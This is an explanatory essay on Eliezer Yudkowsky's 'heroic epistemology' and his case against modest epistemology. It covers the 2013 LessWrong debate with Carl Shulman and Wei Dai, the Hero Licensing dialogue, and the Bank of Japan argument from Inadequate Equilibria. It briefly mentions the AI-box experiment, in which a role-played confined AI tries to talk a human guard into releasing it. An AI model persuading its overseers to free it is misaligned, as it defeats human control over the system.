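# Heroic epistemology: Yudkowsky's case against modesty and deference to experts

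## What the term means and where it comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, used the phrase "heroic epistemology" in 2013 for the way he reasoned about his own work. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Yudkowsky's question was narrower. He asked how someone who hopes to do something very hard and very important should think about their chances. His answer, roughly, was that they should get to work on the hardest part of the problem without first asking whether people like them usually succeed. More loosely, the phrase means trusting one's own reasoning over experts, consensus or statistics about similar cases. Yudkowsky called the opposing attitude "modest epistemology", or "modesty" for short, and argued against it at length in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017).

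The work was AI safety. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that in 2013 was doing mathematical research toward what he called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. He had also founded LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, and the phrase comes from an argument there.

### The 2013 thread

In the summer of 2013 Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, posted a short question on LessWrong titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Yudkowsky and others had said that MIRI's chance was "medium", and Hurford wanted to know what that estimate was based on and what would count as success. He asked because he was comparing MIRI with other places to give. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

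"Medium" probably meant a chance well below even odds. The word seems to go back to older LessWrong arguments about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every other consideration. In those arguments, people distinguished chances small enough to ignore, like winning a lottery, from chances large enough to plan around, like 1% or 10%. Yudkowsky refused to defend MIRI by multiplying a minute chance by the value of saving the world, so he needed the chance to be larger.

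His first reply was fairly conventional. Success meant building a Friendly AI, though he would not consider his life wasted if others continued MIRI's work after MIRI was gone. He judged the odds by taking the world at face value. Nobody else seemed to be doing the same research, so one more person could make more difference than in a field where many people were already working. He also thought it was backwards to infer that a problem must be very hard because it is very important.

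A commenter called Furcas objected that all this bore on whether MIRI would make progress, not on whether it would succeed. Furcas argued that MIRI would get one attempt, in a race against researchers with an easier problem, and that being 80% finished would be worth nothing if the others finished first. When Furcas asked again why the odds were not low, Yudkowsky declined to estimate them. He wrote that people sometimes do the impossible, and that he did not know how to put a probability on that. He asked what odds Furcas would have given in advance to the AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human guard into releasing it, or to his plan to write the world's most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and recruit mathematics olympiad medalists with it. He said they could work out the probability of success after they had succeeded. He added that if Furcas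 did not believe him about "that aspect of heroic epistemology", Furcas was free not to believe him about small probabilities either.

So the phrase came in sideways, undefined, at the end of an answer to a question about odds that contained no odds.

### What Yudkowsky said it meant

Another participant asked for a more precise statement. Yudkowsky replied "Not easily" and suggested that "antiantiheroic epistemology" might be a better name. Two terms from forecasting help explain the double negative. A *reference class* is a group of similar past cases whose success rate is used to predict a new one, and an *outside view* is a forecast made that way. In an example from Yudkowsky's later book, students expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work before, they said one day before the deadline. Their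 past assignments were the reference class, and the outside view would have been right.

Nobody in the thread objected to that kind of forecast as such. Yudkowsky objected to a further rule he thought people attached to it, that it is a fault even to try to distinguish oneself within the reference class. Someone who follows this rule and learns that most people who attempt something fail will conclude that believing oneself an exception would be a kind of vice. Yudkowsky called this view antiheroic epistemology. He thought accurate reasoning contains no such rule, so what he was defending, he said, "cancels out to mere epistemology".

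In Yudkowsky's account of antiantiheroic epistemology, people should think about the problem itself (the "object level", in LessWrong's jargon) rather than about whether they can beat the odds for their class. He does not claim that a given person can beat those odds. His reason is that people who stay engaged with a problem learn more and can take opportunities as they come up. An onlooker who believes in the antiheroic rule will think such a person is claiming to be exceptional, even though the person has made no such claim.

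Yudkowsky's example was the hero of his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Harry thinks about the problems he faces in taking over the universe, and considers whether he is being immodest only when his friend Hermione challenges him. He answers her by doing one thing a normal wizard cannot do. Yudkowsky also did not want Harry or himself to build up elaborate reasons why they were allowed to be heroes, because those reasons would only slow them down when they needed to change their minds.

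The positive half came out in an exchange with Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, who argued that donors with other options needed an estimate of MIRI's chances. Yudkowsky answered that they could ask which option was more likely to lead to an acceptable outcome, without attaching absolute numbers. In his experience, anyone who gets anywhere finds that the plan changed along the way and that the slow parts were not the ones they expected. The opportunities that mattered came only because they had directly attacked the hardest part of the problem they knew about. He said he had no clue how to estimate probabilities like that. He still accepted that people should maximize expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. As a rule of thumb for doing so, he asked whether a rival plan attacked the hardest part of the problem better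 and whether it avoided relying on someone else to perform a miracle.

Yudkowsky thought one alternative on Shulman's list, defense against engineered pathogens, failed on the second count because it left the AI problem for somebody else to solve. The rules allowed some indirect work. MIRI had put resources into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization, partly because teaching people rationality had already brought more resources to Friendly AI and partly because the center would later support itself.

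Yudkowsky said he was willing to call these rules heroic epistemology, and he thought such reasoning "actually correct and normative under these conditions". The conditions were that he expected the problem to kill everyone, saw almost nobody else working on it, and could see a next step to take. He did not say that people should reason this way outside those conditions, for example when choosing a career in accountancy.

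The rules rest on an argument about what forecasts leave out. Suppose MIRI succeeds by a route that nobody could name in 2013. Shulman could then correctly say that the 2013 plan would not have worked. Yudkowsky would reply that only somebody who had stuck with the problem could have found the better route, and that this was foreseeable. This is a reasonable argument for persistence, but it doesn't show how valuable persistence is, and someone working on a hopeless problem could make the same argument.

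The definition only removes a prohibition, and Shulman wrote that he could not possibly disagree with it if it was taken literally. The planning rules go further and prescribe where people should put their money and working lives. Some of the confusion in the thread comes from moving between the two, and critics were not the only ones confused. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote that he was still confused about what heroic epistemology told anyone to do.

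Yudkowsky meant heroic epistemology as a claim about accuracy and firmly rejected the reading that it was a helpful delusion. Shulman had remarked that overconfidence may motivate entrepreneurs without being correct, and he took some of Yudkowsky's arguments as a case for useful overconfidence. Yudkowsky denied ever saying this and said he would not knowingly get the facts wrong to stay motivated. When Muehlhauser linked an article about the "cognitive distortions" of people who get things done, Yudkowsky answered that people with distorted thinking ought to lose, and that if they win, one should look closely at how their thinking differs and find out what makes it more rational.

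He also denied that it was new. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong contributor, worried that Yudkowsky was justifying his course with an epistemology he had invented himself. Yudkowsky replied that he was "a reactionary, not an innovator". He said he was reacting against a newfangled claim that people should let the world burn because they lack "a hero license".

### Neighboring terms

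A *hero license* is the status or credentials that Yudkowsky says people demand before someone may attempt something important. For example, an amateur who proposes to work on a famous open problem might be asked "who are you to try?" before anyone has looked at the proposal.

An *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the case. The students who expected to finish ten days early took this view. Asking people for more detail can make such forecasts worse. In a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, which Yudkowsky retells in the book, people who had described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

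*Deference* is adopting a belief because of who holds it, as when a patient takes a drug on a doctor's word without understanding the doctor's reasons. People often confuse deference with the outside view, since both can count against one's own judgment of a case. A commenter on Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, which appeared in the same season as Yudkowsky's book, pointed out that the two are separate. For example, someone who lowers their hopes for their new restaurant after looking up how many close within a year has taken an outside view without deferring to anyone.

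The same discussion concerns the difference between a person's credence (degree of belief) by their own lights and their credence all things considered. An investor might judge from her own reading that a share is 80% likely to fall, but settle on 50% because she knows that professional traders disagree. The commenter proposed calling the first number an "impression", by analogy with optical illusions in which two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

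*Modest epistemology* is Yudkowsky's name for a family of arguments that one should rarely trust one's own reasoning against experts, peers or base rates. For example, a modest person who thinks she has spotted an error in a central bank's policy concludes that she has probably misunderstood something. A review of *Inadequate Equilibria* on the Bayesian Investor blog summarizes modesty as a reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. The reviewer admits that this summary is loose, and it is too weak for most of the cases that interest Yudkowsky, which involve disagreeing with experts. Yudkowsky applies the word both to explicit doctrines like majoritarianism, the economist-style view that one should adopt the average opinion, and to habits of thought in people who have never endorsed any such theory.

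### From the thread to the book

Much of the book's vocabulary is already in the 2013 comments, where Yudkowsky complained of "outside-view-social-modesty" and of demands for modesty that came with no suggestions for doing better. *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue he largely wrote in 2014 and published in 2017 as a supplement to the book, is an intermediate step. The book contrasts modest epistemology with what he calls *inadequacy analysis*, which means using people's incentives and information to judge whether an institution or field is likely to have found the best answer already. "Heroic epistemology," his earlier name for his own view, is not one of the book's terms.

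The subject had widened too. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument was about a person's chances of doing something. In 2017 he was also asking when a person may believe that the experts are wrong. These are separate questions, because someone could agree with every expert in a field and still be wildly optimistic about their own prospects in it. The looser sense of "heroic epistemology" covers both, which is one reason to distinguish it from what he first meant.

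Yudkowsky opens the book's fifth chapter by explaining his alternative to modesty. He argues that a person may reason about the particular places where civilization might be falling short, and may conclude that they can state a better monetary policy than the Bank of Japan's. He says they should then check that belief against events whenever they can, and revise it in whichever direction the evidence points. He does not claim that everyone can beat their civilization all the time, or that people should put all their savings into a hot stock tip.

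Yudkowsky thinks the outside view beats the inside view where cases are causally alike and both optimism and unforeseen trouble are common, as with Christmas shopping. He thinks it fails in novel situations, which may have no relevantly similar cases or may fit several reference classes with different success rates. Two people can then each insist on the class that favors their side, a stalemate he calls "reference class tennis". He argues that the only way out is to think about causes and decide which similarities matter, which already means taking an inside view.

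Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning that worried him with a conversation he had with a startup founder, whose product he disguises as "snowshoes". The founder had noticed that most companies in a related industry, "flippers", were not very large, and concluded that his own should not expect to outgrow them. Yudkowsky wanted him to ask instead how many existing users of older snowshoes would be better off with the new kind, since customers used snowshoes quite differently from flippers. He said this advice had nothing to do with modesty or confidence. As Yudkowsky saw it, the founder was relying on an industry average instead of thinking about who would buy the product and why. Yudkowsky warns that his retelling is unfair and biased, so it is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how common the habit is.

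The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political forecasters who rely on one big theory do worse on average. Yudkowsky concedes that most people don't drop a theory quickly when the facts go against it, and says that avoiding theories might even protect them. But if the only alternative were having nobody who could handle theories well, he would let twenty people "fail painfully" until one of them learned how. This is a preference about what a community should encourage, and modesty could still be the safer policy for the other nineteen.

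### Later use

The phrase has rarely been used since. Between September 2014 and August 2018, five comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Hurford's thread, including some on two question-and-answer sessions about MIRI and on a post about donating to high-risk charities. They were mostly about MIRI's chances of success. Uses of "heroic epistemology" from 2025 and 2026 are rare, if there are any. People sometimes confuse it with "heroic responsibility", the idea in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story that a person remains responsible for an outcome even after handing the matter to the proper authorities. Heroic responsibility is a view about duty and implies nothing about how likely one is to succeed.

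The term "modesty" caught on better, but its meaning became less precise. In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, one participant suspected that everyone had lost track of what "modest epistemology" was supposed to mean, and guessed that it was something like overusing the outside view, particularly when judging people.

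## Judging one's own chances of success

Yudkowsky objects that when people use reference classes to judge their own prospects, they get the same answer for every ambitious plan. Most people who try to build a giant company or solve a famous problem fail, so the forecast is always some version of "you can't do that", even though some of them succeed. In the 2013 thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he argued that any rule for dismissing MIRI's chances, if the same people applied it evenhandedly, would also have led them to dismiss Google and Apple. They would also have dismissed three to five lesser "impossibilities" that he said he had already achieved, including his Harry Potter fan fiction.

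Yudkowsky thought that some things that look impossible can be done and others can't, and that people can't use the outside view to tell "the possible impossible" from "the impossible impossible". If he is right, a discouraging forecast is very weak evidence that a plan will fail, because a person would hear it whether or not the plan was going to work.

### Shulman's replies

Carl Shulman thought good statistics could do much of this sorting, because a reference class can be narrower than "people who start companies". He had known Mark Zuckerberg in college and, before Facebook, thought he had more entrepreneurial potential than anyone else he knew, based on his intelligence, ambition and early achievements in programming and business. Using data on how such traits relate to success, Shulman put Zuckerberg's expected future wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

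His second example was a young man in British politics who went to Eton, earned a first-class degree in politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, led the Oxford Union and now works as a junior party adviser. Shulman said that such facts account for most of the difference, in log odds, between an ordinary person's chance of becoming prime minister and near-certainty. The man would still probably not become prime minister, because too much depends on luck with elections, the economy and party factions.

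Shulman then applied the same method to Yudkowsky's examples. A model that used the founders' characteristics and the judgment of top investors would have given Apple a medium chance of doing quite well, and somewhere between a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of enormous success. Apple's success doesn't refute such an estimate, because a forecaster who gives each of 500 startups a 1-in-500 chance expects about one of them to succeed. He added that Google's founders committed heavily only after they had an algorithm of obvious commercial value.

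He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had chosen Google and Apple after the fact. Overconfidence is common among both founders who fail and founders who succeed, and the successful ones often fail on their second try, though their odds are somewhat better. A founder's success is therefore weak evidence that their confidence was justified. But the psychology is more complicated than founders simply being overconfident. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) contrasts that common description with laboratory findings on how a task's difficulty affects confidence, so the right correction may differ from one kind of venture to another.

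Shulman and Wei Dai both thought that even a real success did not justify much optimism about a far harder task. Shulman could imagine expecting Nobel-caliber work from a brilliant young scientist, but he would want much stronger evidence before expecting one person to do such work ten times, because nobody ever has. After someone does something "impossible", Dai would expect more successes of about the same difficulty in related fields, but he would keep the odds low for problems that are much harder or need different skills. Solving Friendly AI is much harder than writing very popular fiction, and it needs different skills.

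Shulman's last argument was that Yudkowsky's opinions differed from other analysts' on nearly every question that affected MIRI's chances, and in the direction that made his own work matter more. These questions included how hard AI and Friendly AI were, how competent ordinary AI researchers and governments would be, and how productive a small team could be. This is a serious objection because small biases compound. If five estimates are each too favorable by a factor of two and they are multiplied together, the result is too favorable by a factor of 32. Shulman admitted that someone could suspect him and other analysts of the opposite bias, toward respectable and conservative answers. He still found the coincidence suspicious, and he doubted that MIRI had, say, a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. But he thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk,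 and that a 10% chance of saving the world would be far more than enough reason to act.

### The search for a test

Yudkowsky tried to turn the disagreement into a prediction. He asked Shulman to name the first goal that Shulman was so sure Yudkowsky couldn't reach that success would make Shulman abandon "non-heroic epistemology". This was a fair request, because someone who calls an event nearly impossible should change their mind a lot when it happens.

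Yudkowsky said he had done this himself. He had expected the startup Quixey to fail because its idea wasn't good enough, while his colleague Michael Vassar expected it to succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything. When Quixey got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, he concluded that Vassar could pick out such people in advance. Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar praise a number of people and projects this way, and most had not become like Quixey. Yudkowsky had heard Vassar say it of only one other person, so Quixey's success was stronger evidence of Vassar's judgment to him than to Shulman.

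Shulman said that a surprising success would mostly teach him something about Yudkowsky and the problem, rather than discredit statistics. He still proposed a test: a small MIRI team would have to make two advances in AI as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, and leading AI experts would have to recognize them. Yudkowsky asked whether one would be enough, and said that MIRI might need to keep such results secret. Shulman then suggested that independent experts compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of similarly qualified researchers, with the authorship hidden where possible. If MIRI's workshops turned out to be many times more productive, he would say his model was badly wrong. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence, and did not particularly expect to meet this standard before the end of the world. After several rounds,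 they had not found a test that both accepted.

Yudkowsky usually told doubters that he would go ahead, and that they could explain afterward why his success had been predictable or a fluke. Shulman objected that Yudkowsky had also said this before his failures.

### Errors that nobody notices

The advice to try and see what happens works best when failure is visible, and Wei Dai worried that a failed attempt at Friendly AI might not be recognizable as a failure. He distrusted Yudkowsky's "novel epistemology" because few people had vetted or even understood it, and because most new ideas are wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he was no innovator, but this did not satisfy Wei Dai, who saw a reference class as just an intuitive way of updating on some kinds of evidence. Donors in particular had little inside view of their own to use instead of reference classes. Wei Dai also didn't see why Yudkowsky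 wasn't worried about overconfidence.

He also thought the work could do harm, by speeding up the arrival of AI or, in its later stages, by leading directly to an unfriendly one. If so, a donor could not justify it by multiplying a small chance of success by an enormous benefit, because the harms would have to be counted too.

Wei Dai developed the point in a 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. He accepted Yudkowsky's rule for when to prefer the outside view, and asked why it didn't apply to Friendly AI. Philosophers have fully solved almost none of their important problems, at least to each other's satisfaction. A Friendly AI would have to contain answers to some of those problems and might make those answers permanent, so he asked how a small team could be sure enough of them.

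One commenter replied that this was a selection effect, because philosophical problems become science when people solve them and so drop off the list. Wei Dai answered that most of the problems that left philosophy had solutions people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems in Friendly AI did not seem to be of that kind.

Yudkowsky expected the true answers to be short, perhaps a page or less, once people had cleared up their confusions. He also did not include most philosophers in his reference class. In his view, the ones who couldn't agree about free will had ways of thinking, talking and approaching problems that he would never consider. He named Gary Drescher as the exception. Yudkowsky would be nervous if Drescher had solved free will the same way he had, and had then spent decades failing at another problem with the methods Yudkowsky planned to use.

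This is a reasonable way to choose a reference class, since similar methods should matter more than a shared job title. But it leaves very few people whose failures could count against Yudkowsky. Wei Dai asked who else qualified, and whether the class included the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory, who had missed problems that others found later, or Wei Dai himself, who had independently reached some of the same ideas about decisions. He said he would want Yudkowsky to try if the only danger were wasted donations, but he feared that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong while believing he had solved the problems. He thought this had already happened in ethics, where he found Yudkowsky's claimed solution unconvincing.

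### The avoided question

Part of the quarrel was about how Yudkowsky responded when people asked for his odds of success. Shulman remembered him saying that he needed to believe in success to work productively. Yudkowsky denied it and asked if there was any way to check.

At Shulman's suggestion he emailed Anna Salamon, who had been present on those occasions, and then asked her to post her reply. Her account supports neither man completely. She had never heard him endorse a false belief outright, but she wrote that people seldom do that. More often they "wiggle", steering their attention and the conversation away from the subject, and she thought some of his remarks might have been wiggles. She recalled him saying, roughly, that it would be hard to do top research while estimating a 1% chance of success. She also wrote that he had avoided giving probabilities in many settings and sometimes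 discouraged others from giving them. In one conversation in New York he had seemed a bit upset or defensive, though she added that he had commented on this himself and used techniques to correct for it.

Yudkowsky said he found the subject annoying because it was wasted effort and forced a person into appearing arrogant. That may well be true, and Salamon granted that others could easily misread his annoyance. But she also said that when someone with power over others responds to criticism with annoyance, the others start to hold back. She had done so herself, partly for fear of disturbing Yudkowsky's motivation. Someone in that position will hear fewer objections than people have, even if he is honest about the ones he hears.

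### Ten percent or one in a thousand

*Hero Licensing* expresses the disagreement as two probabilities. In this invented dialogue, set in 2010, a fan fiction reader called Pat Modesto meets the younger Yudkowsky just as he is starting his story. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, says the story will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site and will lead an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist to come to MIRI workshops. The younger Yudkowsky gives a 10% chance to an outcome at least that good. Pat gives it 0.1% and considers that generous.

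Pat estimates Yudkowsky's chances by elimination. Of 500,000 stories, 90% are bad and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Yudkowsky is in the top tenth of those, he has a 1-in-500 chance of being the best, and competition from other sites lowers it to about 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky instead asks himself what bets he would take, without counting competitors. At 20 to 1 he would gladly bet on success, and at 4 to 1 he would start to feel nervous about betting against it. The geometric mean of those odds is about 9 to 1, or a 10% chance of success.

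Pat then multiplies separate probabilities, giving 80% to Yudkowsky's staying enthusiastic, 50% to his writing fast enough, 25% to the story being as good as he imagines, and 50% to his learning quickly enough. The product is 5%, before allowing for how readers will react. This is fifty times Pat's first estimate, so the two agree only if readers' reactions cut it to a fiftieth. Yudkowsky rejects the method because the factors depend on each other, not all of them have to go right, and people can fix things that go wrong. Anyone can make a project look hopeless by listing enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. This is a good warning for anyone who would break MIRI's chances into many parts, as Shulman did, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's estimates of the parts all leaned the same way.

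To justify trusting a number that comes from a feeling about bets, the younger Yudkowsky says he has practiced. On a test that asked for ranges he was 90% sure contained the right answer, nine of his ten ranges did. The stranger mentions a study that found 88% of participants systematically overconfident, and the younger Yudkowsky concludes that matching the best 10% of undergraduates, with some practice, is not especially hard. The inference is reasonable, but the test was short. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. In the thread, Shulman raised a different doubt. He predicted that other people of similar ability with a machine learning background who did well on such quizzes would mostly give MIRI odds closer to his own.

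### Who may count the success

The story did succeed. How much should that move someone who was unsure whether to believe Yudkowsky or Pat?

Yudkowsky's 10% forecast gave the outcome a hundred times the probability that Pat's 0.1% forecast did, so one success favors Yudkowsky's forecast by 100 to 1. A failure favors Pat's forecast by only about 1.11 to 1, because Pat gives failure a probability of 99.9% and Yudkowsky gives it 90%. If the same two forecasts applied to every project, it would take about 44 failures to cancel one success. Shulman had reminded Yudkowsky of roughly half a dozen earlier efforts that had not worked out, including software and AI projects. Six failures would reduce the 100 to 1 ratio only to about 53 to 1.

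All this assumes that someone was following this particular writer before the result was known. Suppose instead that 1,000 writers try, each with an independent 0.1% chance of reaching a fixed level of success, and an observer hears only about a winner. The chance that nobody wins is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one winner is about 63%. If every writer had a 10% chance, a winner would be practically certain. Hearing about a winner therefore favors the 10% figure over the 0.1% figure by 1 to 0.63, or about 1.6 to 1.

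So a friend who heard about the plan in 2010, and would have noticed if it had flopped, can use roughly the 100-to-1 figure. For a reader who discovered MIRI through the fan fiction, the figure is much closer to 1.6. Yudkowsky conceded in the thread that however many impossible things he did, the next person he met would suspect selection bias. In the dialogue, Pat insists that valid evidence should be communicable, and the stranger replies that this holds for perfectly unbiased reasoners. People cannot fully trust their hindsight, so someone who heard the prediction beforehand may rightly be more confident than someone who heard about it later.

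The latecomer can still learn something about the winner's ability. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 writers each have a 10% chance of success and the other 990 each have a 0.1% chance. Each group produces about one winner on average, so a given winner has about a 50% chance of being one of the talented ten, compared with 1% for a writer picked at random. Success is therefore good evidence of ability, which Shulman and Wei Dai never denied, but much weaker evidence that skeptics' odds are wrong for writers in general.

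The 100-to-1 figure also relies on a 10% estimate that Yudkowsky wrote down after he knew the outcome. The stranger admits that Yudkowsky would not have thought in such terms in 2010 and would worry about hindsight bias. Shulman, who knew him then, had not heard such claims until the story was already popular, so he asked when Yudkowsky had made the prediction. If Yudkowsky would have estimated 1% at the time, the ratio falls to 10 to 1. Founders face the same difficulty with their own records. In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed nearly 1,000 firms for over a year and examined whether hindsight bias helps keep entrepreneurs overconfident by giving them a false memory of their mistakes. In one treatment, they showed entrepreneurs their own past forecast errors. Nobody can do the same for Yudkowsky, because there is no record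 of a forecast from 2010.

### The status explanation

Yudkowsky thinks the outside view is a poor guide, and *Inadequate Equilibria* offers a psychological explanation for its appeal. He saves this explanation until he has argued against modesty on its merits. The first of the two emotions he names, *anxious underconfidence*, is a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. His example is someone who liked physics but was on track to become a nurse because success at nursing felt certain. The telltale sign is that a person won't test a pessimistic belief even when the test takes little effort, such as going to one job interview.

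The second is *status regulation*, an urge to slap down people who claim more status than they have. Yudkowsky says he lacks this feeling and took a long time to understand how it works in others. He had assumed that people objected only to those who claimed rewards for things they hadn't done. He came to think that attempting something important also counts as a claim to status, and that others allow it only from people who already have enough. As evidence, he sees people use the outside view to accuse others of overconfidence but almost never of underconfidence, though both are equally mistakes.

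The dialogue illustrates this with a second skeptic, Maude Stevens. Pat, who knows the fan fiction world and its prizes, thinks that writing its most successful story is harder than making an important contribution to AI alignment. Maude, who cares about AI and knows nothing about fan fiction, finds that ridiculous. Each demands the most impressive credentials in the field whose prestige they feel most strongly. Yudkowsky invented both characters, so they clarify his view but aren't evidence that real skeptics think this way.

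Readers of *Hero Licensing* had several objections. One saw no sign in the text that Pat was badly calibrated, and said that Pat was predicting performance from past performance rather than demanding status. Another noted that review counts measure popularity within a community, so the community's pecking order is evidence about who will get them. A third thought that status could explain anything, since challenging experts can also raise a person's standing. This reader thought loss aversion was a better explanation, and that people may avoid ambitious projects for the same reason many would take a certain thousand dollars over a 1% chance of a million. Someone also pointed out that another Harry Potter story had since collected more reviews.

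Other readers defended parts of the argument. One thought Pat had overlooked the important fact that Yudkowsky had already begun writing and felt it was going well. A physicist who has a solution in mind and is making progress on the details deserves more credence than one who merely thinks they could solve the problem if they tried. Another reader realized he had never honestly estimated his own creative ideas' chances of success, because he had not felt allowed to. When he did, he decided he had been foolish to neglect the ideas.

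On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that overconfidence is the more common problem. If half of a group is 90% sure of something and the other half is 90% sure of the opposite, the group is right only half the time. The reply was that groups differ, and that Yudkowsky's claim was about the effective altruists and rationalists he met in person, which people could in principle check. Yudkowsky's evidence was that about 90% of his recent in-person advice had been to aim higher and 10% to be less confident, but the people who ask him for advice may be unusually anxious.

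## When an outsider can know better than the experts

People can also be overconfident about questions that don't concern their own prospects, such as whether a central bank has set the right policy. Yudkowsky uses inadequacy analysis for such questions, which is his way of judging institutions by their incentives and information. He adapted it from the economics of efficient markets.

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his 2017 book, Yudkowsky starts from an old joke. Two economists are walking down a street when one notices a $20 bill. The other says it can't be real, because someone would already have picked it up. On a quiet street this is bad advice. Yudkowsky asked twenty fairly young people, and five had found a $20 bill on the street. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, since thousands of people have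 walked past it and nearly all of them would like $20.

Yudkowsky thinks an outsider shouldn't expect to find errors in stock prices. Firms pay physics PhDs to look for mispriced shares, and pay them more when they beat the market. The traders soon learn whether they were right, and anyone who finds an error makes money from trades that also correct it. Yudkowsky limits the claim to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another, but within that limit he defers to the market as much as anybody. He says he can't predict a 5% move in Microsoft's price over the next two months, and that if he seemed to see such an opportunity, he should distrust his own reasoning first.

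A price is *efficient* relative to a particular person if that person can't predictably improve on it. A mistake is *exploitable* if someone who notices it can gain by acting on it. *Notes on Inadequate Equilibria* (Scattered Thoughts, 2017) gives the example of house prices before a crash, which can be inefficient without being exploitable. Because it is hard to bet against houses, a tenth of investors can keep bidding prices up among themselves while the rest correctly expect a fall.

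*Adequacy* concerns results that people outside the system care about, such as lives saved per dollar. In Yudkowsky's toy example, a research field is adequate at 500 years of healthy life per dollar if someone has already taken up every visible project that does at least that well.

### Why mistakes can last

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In one, decision-makers gain little by doing the right thing, or even lose by it.

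Sometimes the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Yudkowsky's main example is an intravenous formula that American hospitals gave to babies who could not digest food. As he tells it, specialists had known for decades that babies were dying because it contained the wrong fats, and a better formula existed. But the public hears many urgent warnings and can't tell which are sound. Used-car buyers have the same problem, because a seller will call the car reliable whether or not it is.

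The last group is bad equilibria, in which everyone might prefer another arrangement but nobody gains by switching alone. For example, people who dislike Facebook stay because their friends are there. Bad equilibria are hard to fix when a system has more than one fault. If researchers chase citations but funders want to save lives, a single researcher who doesn't care about citations can take on the best neglected project. She won't get funding for it if the funders are also chasing prestige.

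In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised this account but doubted that it covers most cases. In about two-thirds of his struggles with bureaucracies, he eventually found one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. That is one man's experience, but if it is typical, outsiders will often find failures that they could not have predicted from incentives.

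In the book's examples, Yudkowsky mostly asks who makes the decision, what the decision-makers gain if they are right, whether anyone else could profit by correcting them, and whether critics with a good track record think they are wrong. He does not give a fixed checklist.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky once wrote in a draft that Japan's monetary policy was "utterly deranged" because the central bank wasn't creating enough money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since Japan's economy might be slow for other reasons, such as its aging population, the small number of women who worked, and heavy regulation. John had also caught Yudkowsky in mistakes before.

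Yudkowsky replied that one committee controlled Japan's money supply, and that its members earned no bonus if the economy grew. Nobody else could correct the policy. An investor who knew the policy was bad couldn't profit from knowing, because share prices already reflected it. The critics included well-regarded economists such as Ben Bernanke, and the Japanese government itself had pressed the bank to change course. Yudkowsky took his view from economics bloggers rather than working out a better policy himself. He relied above all on Scott Sumner, whose logic he found convincing and whose predictions he had seen come true.

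Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used invented numbers to illustrate the bankers' incentives in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017). Tight money is the respectable policy, so a banker who chooses it scores 10 if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. A banker who chooses loose money also scores 10 for a boom, but scores −10 for a collapse because the policy looks reckless. On these numbers, if tight money has a 20% chance of producing a boom, a banker will prefer loose money only if its chance of producing one is above 60%.

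None of this is evidence that the bank was wrong. Yudkowsky says he would not have been surprised to find it competent, and not very surprised to find it incompetent. His analysis removes a reason to assume the bank knows best, but the case against its policy still depends on the critics.

Then, in January 2013, the government and the bank announced a 2% inflation target, and in April the bank began creating money on a larger scale than normal to buy government bonds (Andolfatto, 2016, *The failure to inflate Japan*). Yudkowsky writes that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3% after a trend of decline, and he took this as proof that the economy had been short of money.

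Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked both claims against official Japanese data. Growth in 2013 was about 2.0%, so the first figure is only a little high. But output had not been falling beforehand, apart from the drop in the Great Recession, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterward. Inflation didn't settle at the target either. It jumped in April 2014, almost certainly because of a sales tax increase, and otherwise stayed low until 2022. Kumakura (2016), in *Japan's Monetary Policy Misadventure*, called the new policy misconceived, arguing that Japan's deflation had been small and partly a statistical artifact.

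Sumner responded that the policy probably did raise output for a time. Unemployment fell, share prices rose, and growth held up even though the working-age population was growing much more slowly. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong, but he agreed that "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Others argued that the policy never produced lasting inflation, so it didn't properly test what Yudkowsky had wanted. Barnett answered that if the old policy had really been costing trillions, even a partial correction should have had a noticeable effect.

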